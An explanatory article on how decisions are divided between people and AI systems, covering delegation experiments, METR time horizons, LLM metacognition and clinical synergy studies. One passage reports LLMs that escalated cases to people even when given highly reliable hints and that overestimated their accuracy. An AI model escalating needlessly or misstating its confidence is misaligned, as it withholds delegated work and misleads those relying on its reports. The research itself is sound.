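# Human–AI collaboration and the delegation of decisions: who should decide what, and what is relevant

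## What does it mean to delegate a decision to an AI system?

Delegating a decision means letting another party make it. A bank that lets software approve small loans without human review has delegated those approvals, but a loan officer who reads the software's recommendation and then decides for herself has only taken advice. Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) in both ways. An AI system can also delegate to a person, by passing on a case when its confidence is low. Research on human–AI collaboration is about how to divide decisions between people and AI, and when the two together decide better than either would alone.

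### The parts of a decision

Making a decision involves deciding what information counts, producing options, predicting what each option would lead to, weighing those outcomes against one another, choosing an option, acting on it, and checking the results. An organisation can give each of these tasks to a person, an AI system or both.

A home insurer receives an ordinary claim for €9,000 to replace a kitchen floor and cabinets after a pipe burst under the sink.

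The file for a water damage claim holds photographs, a plumber's invoice, the policy and the claimant's earlier claims. A claims handler can read it all and pick out what matters, an AI system can read it and summarise it for her, or the system can write a summary and she can ask for whatever is missing. Choosing what to include can shape the decision, even though it looks like clerical work, because a fact left out at this stage cannot affect anything later. If the policy excludes slow leaks, the outcome depends on whether the pipe burst or had dripped for months, and a summary that omits the word "corrosion" from the plumber's invoice nearly settles the claim.

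The options come next: pay in full, pay part, refuse, or send an adjuster to look. Older claims software works from a fixed list, but a human handler may think of an option that isn't on it, such as paying for emergency drying today and arguing about the cabinets later. A large language model (LLM) may do so too. An LLM is an AI system that is trained on text, answers questions and carries out written instructions.

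Prediction suits machines well here because an insurer has thousands of old claims with known outcomes, from which a system can estimate repair costs or the probability of fraud. Past claims can't settle how many honest claimants may wait three weeks for an adjuster so that the insurer catches one dishonest one. Somebody has to weigh one kind of mistake against the other, and people often do this without noticing. Suppose the system gives each claim a probability of fraud, p. Holding a claim back is worthwhile when p times the harm of paying a fraudulent claim exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of delaying an honest one. A manager who tells the system to hold every claim above p = 0.3 has therefore treated a missed fraud as 7/3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a delayed honest claim, and the software applies her judgment to every claim.

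When an insurer handles a claim, choosing means deciding how much to pay, and acting means sending the money and the letter. To check the results, the insurer might have a person re-examine one file in fifty, or run a second AI system that looks for similar claims with different results.

If software selected the documents, offered a single option and estimated the cost, the handler who signs the payment has contributed little. Her formal right to decide may not give her real control over the outcome.

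### Advice, and delegation in two directions

With *advice*, the AI system recommends €7,200 and the handler decides. She can compare the recommendation with the file.

In *delegation of single cases*, she goes through the claims and passes some to the AI, and the insurer pays whatever amount it sets. Here she has to judge instead, before seeing the AI's answer, whether it will do better than she would.

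An insurer can also *delegate a whole task*, such as deciding all water-damage claims under €2,000. Nobody selects individual cases any more, because a manager decided in advance to delegate the whole category. To make that decision, she needed to know how the system performs across the category and how bad its worst mistakes are.

Finally, *the AI can delegate to a person*. The system takes every claim first, settles most of them, and passes those it is unsure about to the handler, whose decision is final. The system's estimate of its own limits, rather than the handler's judgement, now determines who decides each claim. The direction of delegation affects the result. In experiments on classifying images, people delegated to an AI less well than the AI delegated to people.

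The borders between these arrangements are not sharp in practice. A handler whose formal role is to decide with the AI system's advice, but who accepts every recommendation within four seconds, is in effect delegating the decisions to the system.

### Some terms, with one set of claims

Suppose a handler and an AI system each judge the same 100 claims, and a careful audit later establishes that the handler was right on 80 and the AI on 85.

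Suppose a claims handler gets 20 of 100 claims wrong and an AI gets 15 wrong. Their errors are *complementary* if they fall on different claims. If the two never make a mistake on the same claim, someone who always knew which one to follow would get all 100 right. If the AI's 15 mistakes are all on claims the handler also got wrong, no way of choosing between their answers can get more than 85 right.

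*Metaknowledge* is the ability to tell which cases you will get right and which you will get wrong. A claims handler has it if she knows that she is good at assessing kitchens and poor at assessing roofs. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If an AI is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is possible without metaknowledge. A handler who is right on 80 claims in 100 and says "80% sure" every time is perfectly calibrated, but has no idea which 20 she got wrong.

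*Routing* is a rule that sends each case either to a person or to the AI, usually based on how confident one of them is. An insurer might let the AI settle every claim where its confidence is above 95% and send the rest to a claims handler.

If the two of them together get 83 claims right, that is *augmentation*: better than the handler alone, though worse than the AI. If they get 90 right, it is *synergy*, because the result beats both. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define the same thing formally under the name "complementarity". Write L for the loss, a measure of total error on a set of cases. Synergy then requires

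L(team) < min{ L(person), L(AI) },

while augmentation requires only L(team) < L(person).

Ferrario and colleagues point out limits to this definition. One can compute the losses only once the right answers are known, so synergy measures past performance and doesn't directly help the handler with her current claim. Synergy is also relative to how well the handler and the AI each do alone. If the handler gets 40 of 100 claims right, the AI gets 45, and together they get 50, they achieve synergy even though half the claimants receive the wrong answer. The definition also leaves out the time and effort the improvement took.

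A joint answer can also differ from what either party would have chosen alone. If the handler would pay €9,000 and the AI €7,200, they may settle on €8,100 after comparing their assessments. Routing cannot produce that figure because it always picks one of the two answers.

### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

The question of who should do what is older than modern AI. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that included a list of what people and machines each do better. According to the list, machines were better at speed, routine repetition, calculation and doing many things at once, while people were better at perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts at the right moment, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Engineers used the list to assign whole functions to one side or the other. In 2000 Raja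 Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a finer division in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, carrying it out) and described a ten-point scale of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. The level can differ between stages of the same task. For example, an insurer might fully automate reading files but hardly automate choosing the payment.

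Much of the human column on Fitts's list, which covers what people were thought to do better than machines, is out of date. Machines now perceive patterns and recall relevant facts very well. Judgement is the item people still argue over.

### How much work can people hand over?

The best-known measure is the "50% time horizon", introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need to do it.

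To find it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

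where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Anyone who wants 80% reliability has to accept shorter tasks: a quarter of h if b is 1, and about a tenth of h if b is 0.6.

In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added harder tasks to the set and found horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. Some press accounts give higher figures. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a full working week, a figure from the news site The Information.

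A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI is usually several times faster on the ones it completes. An employer can't hand over just any 27-hour job, because the tasks measured are self-contained, and METR compares the human side to a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project and needs longer than an experienced colleague would. The 50% success rate is also an average, and how the successes are spread across tasks matters a good deal for delegation. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer ones have long overtaken, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who could tell those groups apart in advance would have got far more out of the model than one who saw only the average.

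The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

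The models are weaker at work without a checkable answer. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also trailed people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated recent models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The set has few such tasks, so it is hard to project a trend from them.

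The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary commerce. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, give AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and count how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent then managed 2.5%. The latest scores, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, are these:

| Model | Projects at or above the professional's standard |
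|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

Even after a sixteenfold rise in about a year, the best of these models falls below the professional's standard on nearly six projects in ten, so a client who delegates to it still needs a way to tell which work is good enough to use.

Figures from inside companies are lower than METR's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). That would mean agents succeed half the time on tasks of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27, although the tasks and perhaps the models differ. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap. It estimates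 that horizons at 80% reliability are about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Some of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam addresses. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees.

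The difference is most likely due to context. An employee's task depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge of the project, and METR deliberately leaves such context out of its tasks.

OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company divides research work between people and AI agents. The agents carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

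## Why did people delegate to AI worse than AI delegated to people?

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest comparison of the two directions of delegation. In it, people and an AI identified what was in the same 100 photographs. When the AI passed the photographs it was unsure about to people, the two together did better than either alone. When people could pass photographs to the AI, the combined result was slightly worse than the AI's alone. The researchers attribute the difference to metaknowledge, meaning how well each could judge its own ability. The AI's confidence predicted its errors well, but people's confidence predicted theirs poorly on hard photographs.

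Fügener and colleagues set three conditions for useful delegation. The two parties must make complementary errors. The delegator must recognise which cases to hand over, which mainly requires knowing its own limits, and must then act on that knowledge by following a sensible rule. An AI follows whatever rule its designers write, but a person has to think of one and be willing to stick to it.

### One hundred photographs

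The photographs came from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. For each photograph, participants chose among ten labels, each illustrated by 13 example pictures. The AI was Inception v3, a Google image classifier that gives every label a score, which can be read as the probability that the label is right. Its top scores on the 100 photographs averaged 0.769 and it got 77 right, so on average it was almost perfectly calibrated.

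In August 2018 the researchers recruited 449 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and split them at random into three groups. The first group classified all 100 photographs alone. The second could also press a button to delegate a photograph to the AI. These participants knew the AI's overall accuracy, but they never saw the answer it gave on their behalf. The third group did the same task as the first, and the researchers combined their answers with the AI's afterwards. Everyone earned 50 cents plus 5 cents per correct answer, whether it came from the participant or the AI.

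The AI's delegation rule had four steps:

1. Take the label with the highest score as the AI's answer.
2. Compare that score with 0.717, the average accuracy of the people who worked alone.
3. If the score is at least 0.717, keep the AI's answer.
4. If the score is lower, use the person's answer instead.

Suppose the AI's best label for a photograph scores 0.55. A typical person labels about 72% of photographs correctly, so the rule is to delegate this one to a person. The rule worked well, although it crudely assumes that a person is equally likely to be right on every photograph, including ones that nearly everybody gets wrong.

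| Who decided | Photographs correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegating to people | 87.0% |
| Always choosing the right answer if either had it | 89.9% |

The ability to delegate raised people's accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Delegating to people raised the AI's accuracy by 10 points, more than three quarters of the possible 12.9. The choice of human partner mattered little, since only three of the 146 pairs scored below the AI alone. The exact threshold for delegating also mattered little, as any value between 0.65 and 0.81 kept accuracy above 84%.

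Participants who chose case by case whether to delegate to the AI scored 74 on average, less than the 77 they could have scored by delegating all 100 times.

The ceiling of 89.9% means that the person and the AI were both wrong on about ten photographs in 100. The AI was wrong on 23, so the person was right on more than half of those, roughly 13. The person would have been right on even more of them if the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, because both would then have been wrong on only six or seven photographs.

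To see where people's delegation went wrong, the researchers compared how often people delegated each photograph with how hard it was for people working alone. On the 59 photographs that at least 70% of people got right, they delegated sensibly, handing over the harder ones more often. On the other 41, they were about as likely to keep a photograph that only a fifth of people could identify as one that more than half could.

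### Teaching people the AI's rule

Study 2 was designed to test whether people delegated poorly because they lacked metaknowledge, or because they hadn't thought of a good rule or didn't want to hand work to a machine. In it, 453 new participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as it liked. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every photograph rated below 4 and answer the rest. For a third group, the software applied that rule automatically.

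| Group | Share delegated | Photographs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Under the rules, people handed the AI two and a half times as many photographs as under free choice and scored two or three percentage points higher. Only the enforced rule's improvement over free choice was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.048). Neither rule produced a result distinguishable from the AI's 77.0%.

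People delegated worse because, although they could tell hard photographs from easy ones, they couldn't tell which hard ones they had a good chance of getting right. Their certainty ratings were still related to their accuracy. In the free-choice group, people were right on 43% of the photographs they kept at certainty 1, and on 52%, 68% and 87% at certainties 2, 3 and 4. They also delegated more when they felt less sure. But difficulty accounted for only 1% of the variation in average certainty among the 41 harder photographs, compared with 65% among the 59 easier ones.

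Fügener and colleagues reject algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid algorithms even when they perform better, as an explanation. They conclude that participants were willing to use the AI but lacked the ability to use it well. The evidence that participants misjudged their own abilities (poor metaknowledge) is strong, but the evidence that they weren't reluctant to delegate is weaker. A quarter of the free-choice group delegated one photograph or none. People under the enforced rule also reported more certainty than the other groups, regardless of difficulty, and the researchers suggest that some may have done so to avoid automatic delegation.

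Overlapping errors probably contributed too. In the enforced group, people kept about two thirds of the photographs. If they got 87% of those right, as the free-choice group did at certainty 4, the AI must have got about 59% of the rest right, far below its usual 77%. If inflated ratings lowered people's accuracy on the kept photographs to 83%, the AI's accuracy on the rest would be 67%. Either way, many of the photographs people were unsure about were also hard for the AI, so delegating them helped little. To do much better, people would have needed to pick out the photographs that they would get wrong and the AI would get right, and they couldn't do that from their own uncertainty alone.

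### Feedback and blurred pictures

In Study 3, in February 2021, the researchers tested whether people learn to delegate when they can see the results. After each photograph, half of the 289 participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one. This feedback made no measurable difference. People with feedback delegated 12.4% of photographs and got 54.4% right, against 12.0% and 53.4% without it. Even with feedback, people's certainty was unrelated to difficulty on the hard photographs.

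These participants did far worse than those of 2018, which the researchers attribute to careless work on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic. That makes the study hard to interpret. The AI was right 77% of the time and the participants about half the time, so they could have gained more than 20 percentage points by delegating everything, but the median participant delegated one photograph. Missing metaknowledge on hard cases can't fully explain this. People can notice over many photographs that the AI does better without knowing their own limits precisely, so inattention or reluctance to delegate must also have played a part.

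People may also be too slow to learn how accurate an AI is. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compares how participants changed their beliefs about an AI's accuracy with the changes that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would prescribe. Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate delegated more to it.

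In Study 4, the researchers lowered the resolution of the photographs so that they no longer resembled the ones the AI had learned from, and the AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%. People alone got 48.1% right. People who could delegate to the AI got 51.2% right, and delegated only 7.6% of the photographs. When the researchers simulated delegation by the AI, accuracy reached about 63% with a threshold of 0.50, and was higher than that of either the AI or people alone at every threshold below 0.95. The AI's scores therefore still separated its better answers from its worse ones, even though it was wrong nearly half the time.

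### How far the result carries

The researchers calculated the 87% figure without having an AI pass photographs to anyone during the experiment. The people whose answers they used had classified all 100 photographs, and the researchers assumed that they would have given the same answers to photographs passed to them by an AI.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. Participants judged whether an animal was present in 80 pictures that an AI had been too unsure to decide. Each person saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both. The messages changed people's accuracy, which was highest when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. The assumption is therefore false, but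 the result is encouraging because a well-designed handover could improve on the answers people gave without knowing about the AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI withheld predictions that seemed likely to mislead clinicians. This partly reversed the drop in treatment accuracy caused by inaccurate predictions, but clinicians who knew that the AI was abstaining made significantly more false-negative errors, in which a real problem goes unnoticed. Perhaps some of them took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Similarly, if an insurer's software refers doubtful claims to a human handler, the wording on the screen could change which mistakes the handler makes.

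The choice of participants also limits how far the results apply. Online workers earning a few cents per photograph have less reason to reflect on their own abilities than a radiologist or a claims handler does. Fügener and colleagues excluded workers with poor ratings and required everyone to pass a test. They also cite earlier research in which training barely improved metaknowledge and some experts had less of it than novices. Those findings are a reason not to assume that professionals would do better, but they don't show how professionals would delegate.

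The AI's age is a more important limitation. Inception v3 classifies images by assigning a probability to each label in a fixed list. An LLM produces text, so one has to ask it for a confidence figure or compute one from the probabilities of the words it chose, and the two figures can differ. Inception v3 delegated well because its confidence scores were informative, so the result applies to newer systems only to the extent that their scores are equally informative.

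### Measuring metaknowledge in an AI

Researchers call this form of metaknowledge *metacognitive sensitivity*. A person can have it without being well calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. Although she is badly calibrated, her sensitivity is perfect, so an organisation could delegate exactly the cases she gets wrong by passing on everything below 100%. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor sensitivity, because one can rescale the confidence scores afterwards, whereas improving sensitivity usually means changing the model or its training.

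A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is useless, and 1 means it separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly. But a model's AUC tends to rise simply because the model is better at the task. Psychologists have a way to correct for this, which Servajean and Servajean applied to LLMs.

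Take the task of deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. Let H be the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, and F the share of negative sentences that it wrongly calls positive. Its skill at the task is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Next, consider only the confidence ratings, and work out what skill an ideal judge would need to produce ratings that informative. That number is called meta-d′. The ratio meta-d′/d′ then shows how much of the available information the model's confidence reflects, and 1 is normally the maximum.

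Servajean and Servajean ran GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-way classification tasks, each with at least 10,000 sentences. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models had substantial metaknowledge, but none used all the information available. The correction reversed one comparison. DeepSeek had a higher AUC when judging sentiment than Mistral had when telling spoken from written sentences, but a lower ratio.

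Most work isn't a choice between two answers, which makes metacognitive sensitivity harder to measure. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) argues that meta-d′ is not well defined for open-ended questions and uses a different measure. It also reports that its automatic scorer missed 53% of the answers that human judges accepted from one model, because it failed to recognize correct answers inside longer sentences. Such errors make a model look overconfident when it is only wordy. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), describes the sensitivity of LLMs as generally weak to moderate and cites evidence that long reasoning can improve a model's answers while making its confidence a worse guide to whether they are correct.

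Informative confidence is still no use unless the model acts on it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set out a rule for when an LLM should pass a case to a person. Let p be the model's chance of being right, w the cost of a wrong decision and l the cost of the person's time. If the person is always right, the model should pass on the case when

p < 1 − l/w.

When an error costs four times as much as the person's time, the threshold is 75%. The rule for the photographs instead assumed that the person could make mistakes but that their time cost nothing. If q is the person's accuracy, accounting for both mistakes and the cost of time gives p < q − l/w, so people who make mistakes and whose time is expensive should receive fewer cases.

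DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tested eight LLMs on hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. They gave each model a hint with a stated accuracy and estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half its cases. For GPT-5-mini this was 53%, so it acted on hints little better than chance. For two other models the fitted value was above 100%, so they tended to escalate even when the hint was highly reliable. Model size did not predict caution. Without the hint, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition.

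Better instructions helped somewhat. With extended reasoning and a statement of the costs, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating 87% of the time, up from 65%. Training helped most. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, the small model Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly every time but once, even on film preferences, which were not in its training. But it relied on the hint for its accuracy. Without one, it made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned the calculation but still lacked the metaknowledge to estimate p itself. Newer and larger models may do better at both.

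Sometimes an AI agent needs a missing fact from a person more than it needs her decision. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures whether agents ask at the right moments. Precision P is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real gap in its instructions, and recall R is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. The score is 2PR/(P + R). If an agent asks ten questions, four of which concern real gaps, and resolves two of the four gaps in its instructions, it has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 0.5 and a score of 0.44. Asking about everything lowers precision, and never asking makes recall zero.

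### What improves delegation

If people delegate badly because they misjudge whether they or the AI will do better, information about both should help. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 240 people the age, education, occupation and working hours of twelve Americans. Participants had to say whether each American earned more than $50,000 a year, and could delegate any of the twelve decisions to an AI. One group got no further help. Another could look up how income varied with each attribute, a third could look up how accurate the AI was for each attribute, and a fourth could look up both.

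Joint accuracy rose by 1.7 points with the income data and 2.5 points with the data on the AI, but neither gain was statistically significant. With both, it rose by 7.2 points. The group given both did not delegate significantly more cases than the group without help, so Spitzer and colleagues conclude that its members chose better cases to delegate. That fits the metaknowledge account, in which people must compare their own ability with the AI's. But some of the gain may have come from the income data helping people with the cases they kept.

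An organisation can also choose an AI whose confidence is more informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) studied this with advice instead of delegation. Its 110 participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and said which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. Each participant worked with one of five simulated assistants.

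| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The assistant that was right 55% of the time helped people more than three of the four that were right 66% of the time, because people could tell from its confidence when to ignore it.

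Li and Steyvers also derive how well an ideal user would do. Let q be the person's accuracy and a the AI's, and let d be the distance between the AI's typical confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations. (The confidence is on a log-odds scale, where logit x = ln(x/(1 − x)).) Suppose that she follows the AI exactly when its confidence makes it more likely than she is to be right. Her final accuracy is then

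a[1 − Φ(r)] + q[aΦ(r) + (1 − a)Φ(r + d)], with r = (logit q − logit a)/d − d/2,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The part before the plus sign counts the cases where she follows the AI and it is right. The rest counts the cases where she relies on herself and is right. For a person who is right 55% of the time, the formula gives 71% with the 66%-accurate assistant whose AUC is 0.76, and 77% with the 55%-accurate one. The participants reached 69% and 78%. The formula assumes that she knows exactly how the AI's confidence relates to its accuracy, and the participants had some chance to learn this, since they saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials. If she were only guessing, the AI's confidence would make no difference, because she should always follow it.

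People who know their field and care about the result can delegate much better than the online workers did. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran live trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16. Any player, human or AI, could interrupt a question to answer it, but a wrong interruption lost the team points and shut all its members out of that question. Between questions, a team could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. Leaving it unmuted meant delegating to it, because its answers counted before anyone could check them. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and an AI interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

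Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. The teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every question and answer in advance. However, only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost points. The gains are estimates, since nobody can know whether a person would have answered correctly if the AI had been muted.

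The players had an easier judgement to make than the people sorting photographs. They could tell from an AI's results whether its record was good enough to let it continue, and didn't have to predict their own success on a single case. They also learned, whereas feedback had not helped the online workers in 2021. In another part of the game, teams first answered without help, then saw answers from two AIs and settled on a final one. When the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which a team picked the correct one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

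When people and AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers worked about as well as chance. People were also better at knowing when to interrupt, with 20.0% of their interruptions wrong against 29.4% for the AIs. The questions targeted known weaknesses of AI, and the agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer ones have since overtaken. Even so, people had better metaknowledge than the AIs here, the reverse of the result with Inception v3 and online workers.

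## What must hold for a person and an AI together to beat both alone?

If a claims handler and an AI system both judge a claim fraudulent, they will normally treat it as fraudulent, so what they gain or lose by working together depends mostly on the claims where they disagree. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) turn this into exact conditions for synergy and compare them with the results of seven clinical studies.

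### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Each yes-or-no case gets a three-digit pattern showing whether the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0), in that order. For example, 101 means that the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final decision was right. There are eight possible patterns.

The table gives their counts in two of the studies. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans. In the other, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions in 504 video clips. The clinicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision.

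| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final decision | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | The AI was right, but the person kept a wrong answer | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | The AI was right, and the person switched to its answer | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | The person was right, but switched to the AI's wrong answer | 21 | 540 |
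| 101 | The person was right, and kept that answer against the AI's | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final decision | 947 | 6,464 |
| | Total | 1,548 | 10,580 |

Write P(101) for the share of cases with pattern 101, and so on. The final decision is right in the four patterns that end in 1, and the AI is right in the four with 1 in the middle:

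joint accuracy = P(001) + P(011) + P(101) + P(111)

AI accuracy = P(010) + P(011) + P(110) + P(111)

Patterns 011 and 111 appear in both lines, so they cancel out when we subtract the second from the first:

gain over the AI = [P(001) + P(101)] − [P(010) + P(110)]

The gain over the AI is thus the share of AI errors put right minus the share of correct AI answers spoiled. The same subtraction for the person gives

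gain over the person = [P(001) + P(011)] − [P(100) + P(110)].

Synergy means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The radiologists corrected 203 AI errors but replaced 249 correct AI answers with wrong ones, a net loss of 46 cases, or 3.0 percentage points, compared with the AI alone. They were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 80% of the time, so its help improved their accuracy (augmentation) without producing synergy. The endoscopists corrected 1,199 AI errors and replaced 424 correct answers with wrong ones. Their accuracy with the AI was 80%, 7.3 points above the AI's alone and 3.4 above their own.

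### When disagreements produce synergy

The main theorem of Campagner and colleagues concerns pairs whose final decision always follows the two when they agree. Patterns 001 and 110 then never occur, so the gain over the AI is P(101) − P(010) and the gain over the person is P(011) − P(100). Such a pair has synergy exactly when both of these hold:

- When the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more than half the time.
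- When it sides with the AI against the person, the person is wrong more than half the time.

If the AI is more accurate than the person, a pair that beats the AI also beats the person, so only the condition on siding with the person needs checking. The radiologists failed this condition, because they kept their own answer 440 times when the AI disagreed and were right in only 202 of those cases (46%). The endoscopists met it. They kept their own answer 1,205 times and were right in 79% of those cases.

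Doctors sometimes reject an answer that they and the AI had both given. Synergy then requires P(101) − P(010) and P(011) − P(100) each to exceed P(110) − P(001), the net harm from rejecting shared answers. In a study of spinal X-rays, orthopaedists rejected a shared answer in 26 of 288 decisions and were wrong to do so 16 times. Their gain was still the largest in the seven studies because they settled disagreements with the AI so well.

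| Study | Person | AI | Joint | Right when keeping own answer against the AI | Right when switching to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% | 83% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% | 69% |
| Bowel inflammation, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% | 75% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% | 55% |
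| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% | 60% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% | 88% |

Only the last three studies had synergy, and only in those were people more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call the failure of the other four a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts don't support that explanation well, because clinicians in those four studies overrode the AI in 68% to 87% of disagreements. They had trouble choosing when to override it. The radiologists were right in 44% of all their disagreements with the AI, so overrides picked at random would have been right about 44% of the time. Their actual overrides were right 46% of the time. The endoscopists were right in 58% of disagreements and 79% of overrides, which suggests much better metaknowledge.

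A more accurate AI makes the condition harder to meet because the AI is right in more of the disagreements. But seven studies are too few to establish a general rule. Five of them also used a simulated AI, so the researchers partly determined how easy its errors were to spot. The two that used a real AI, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, both found synergy.

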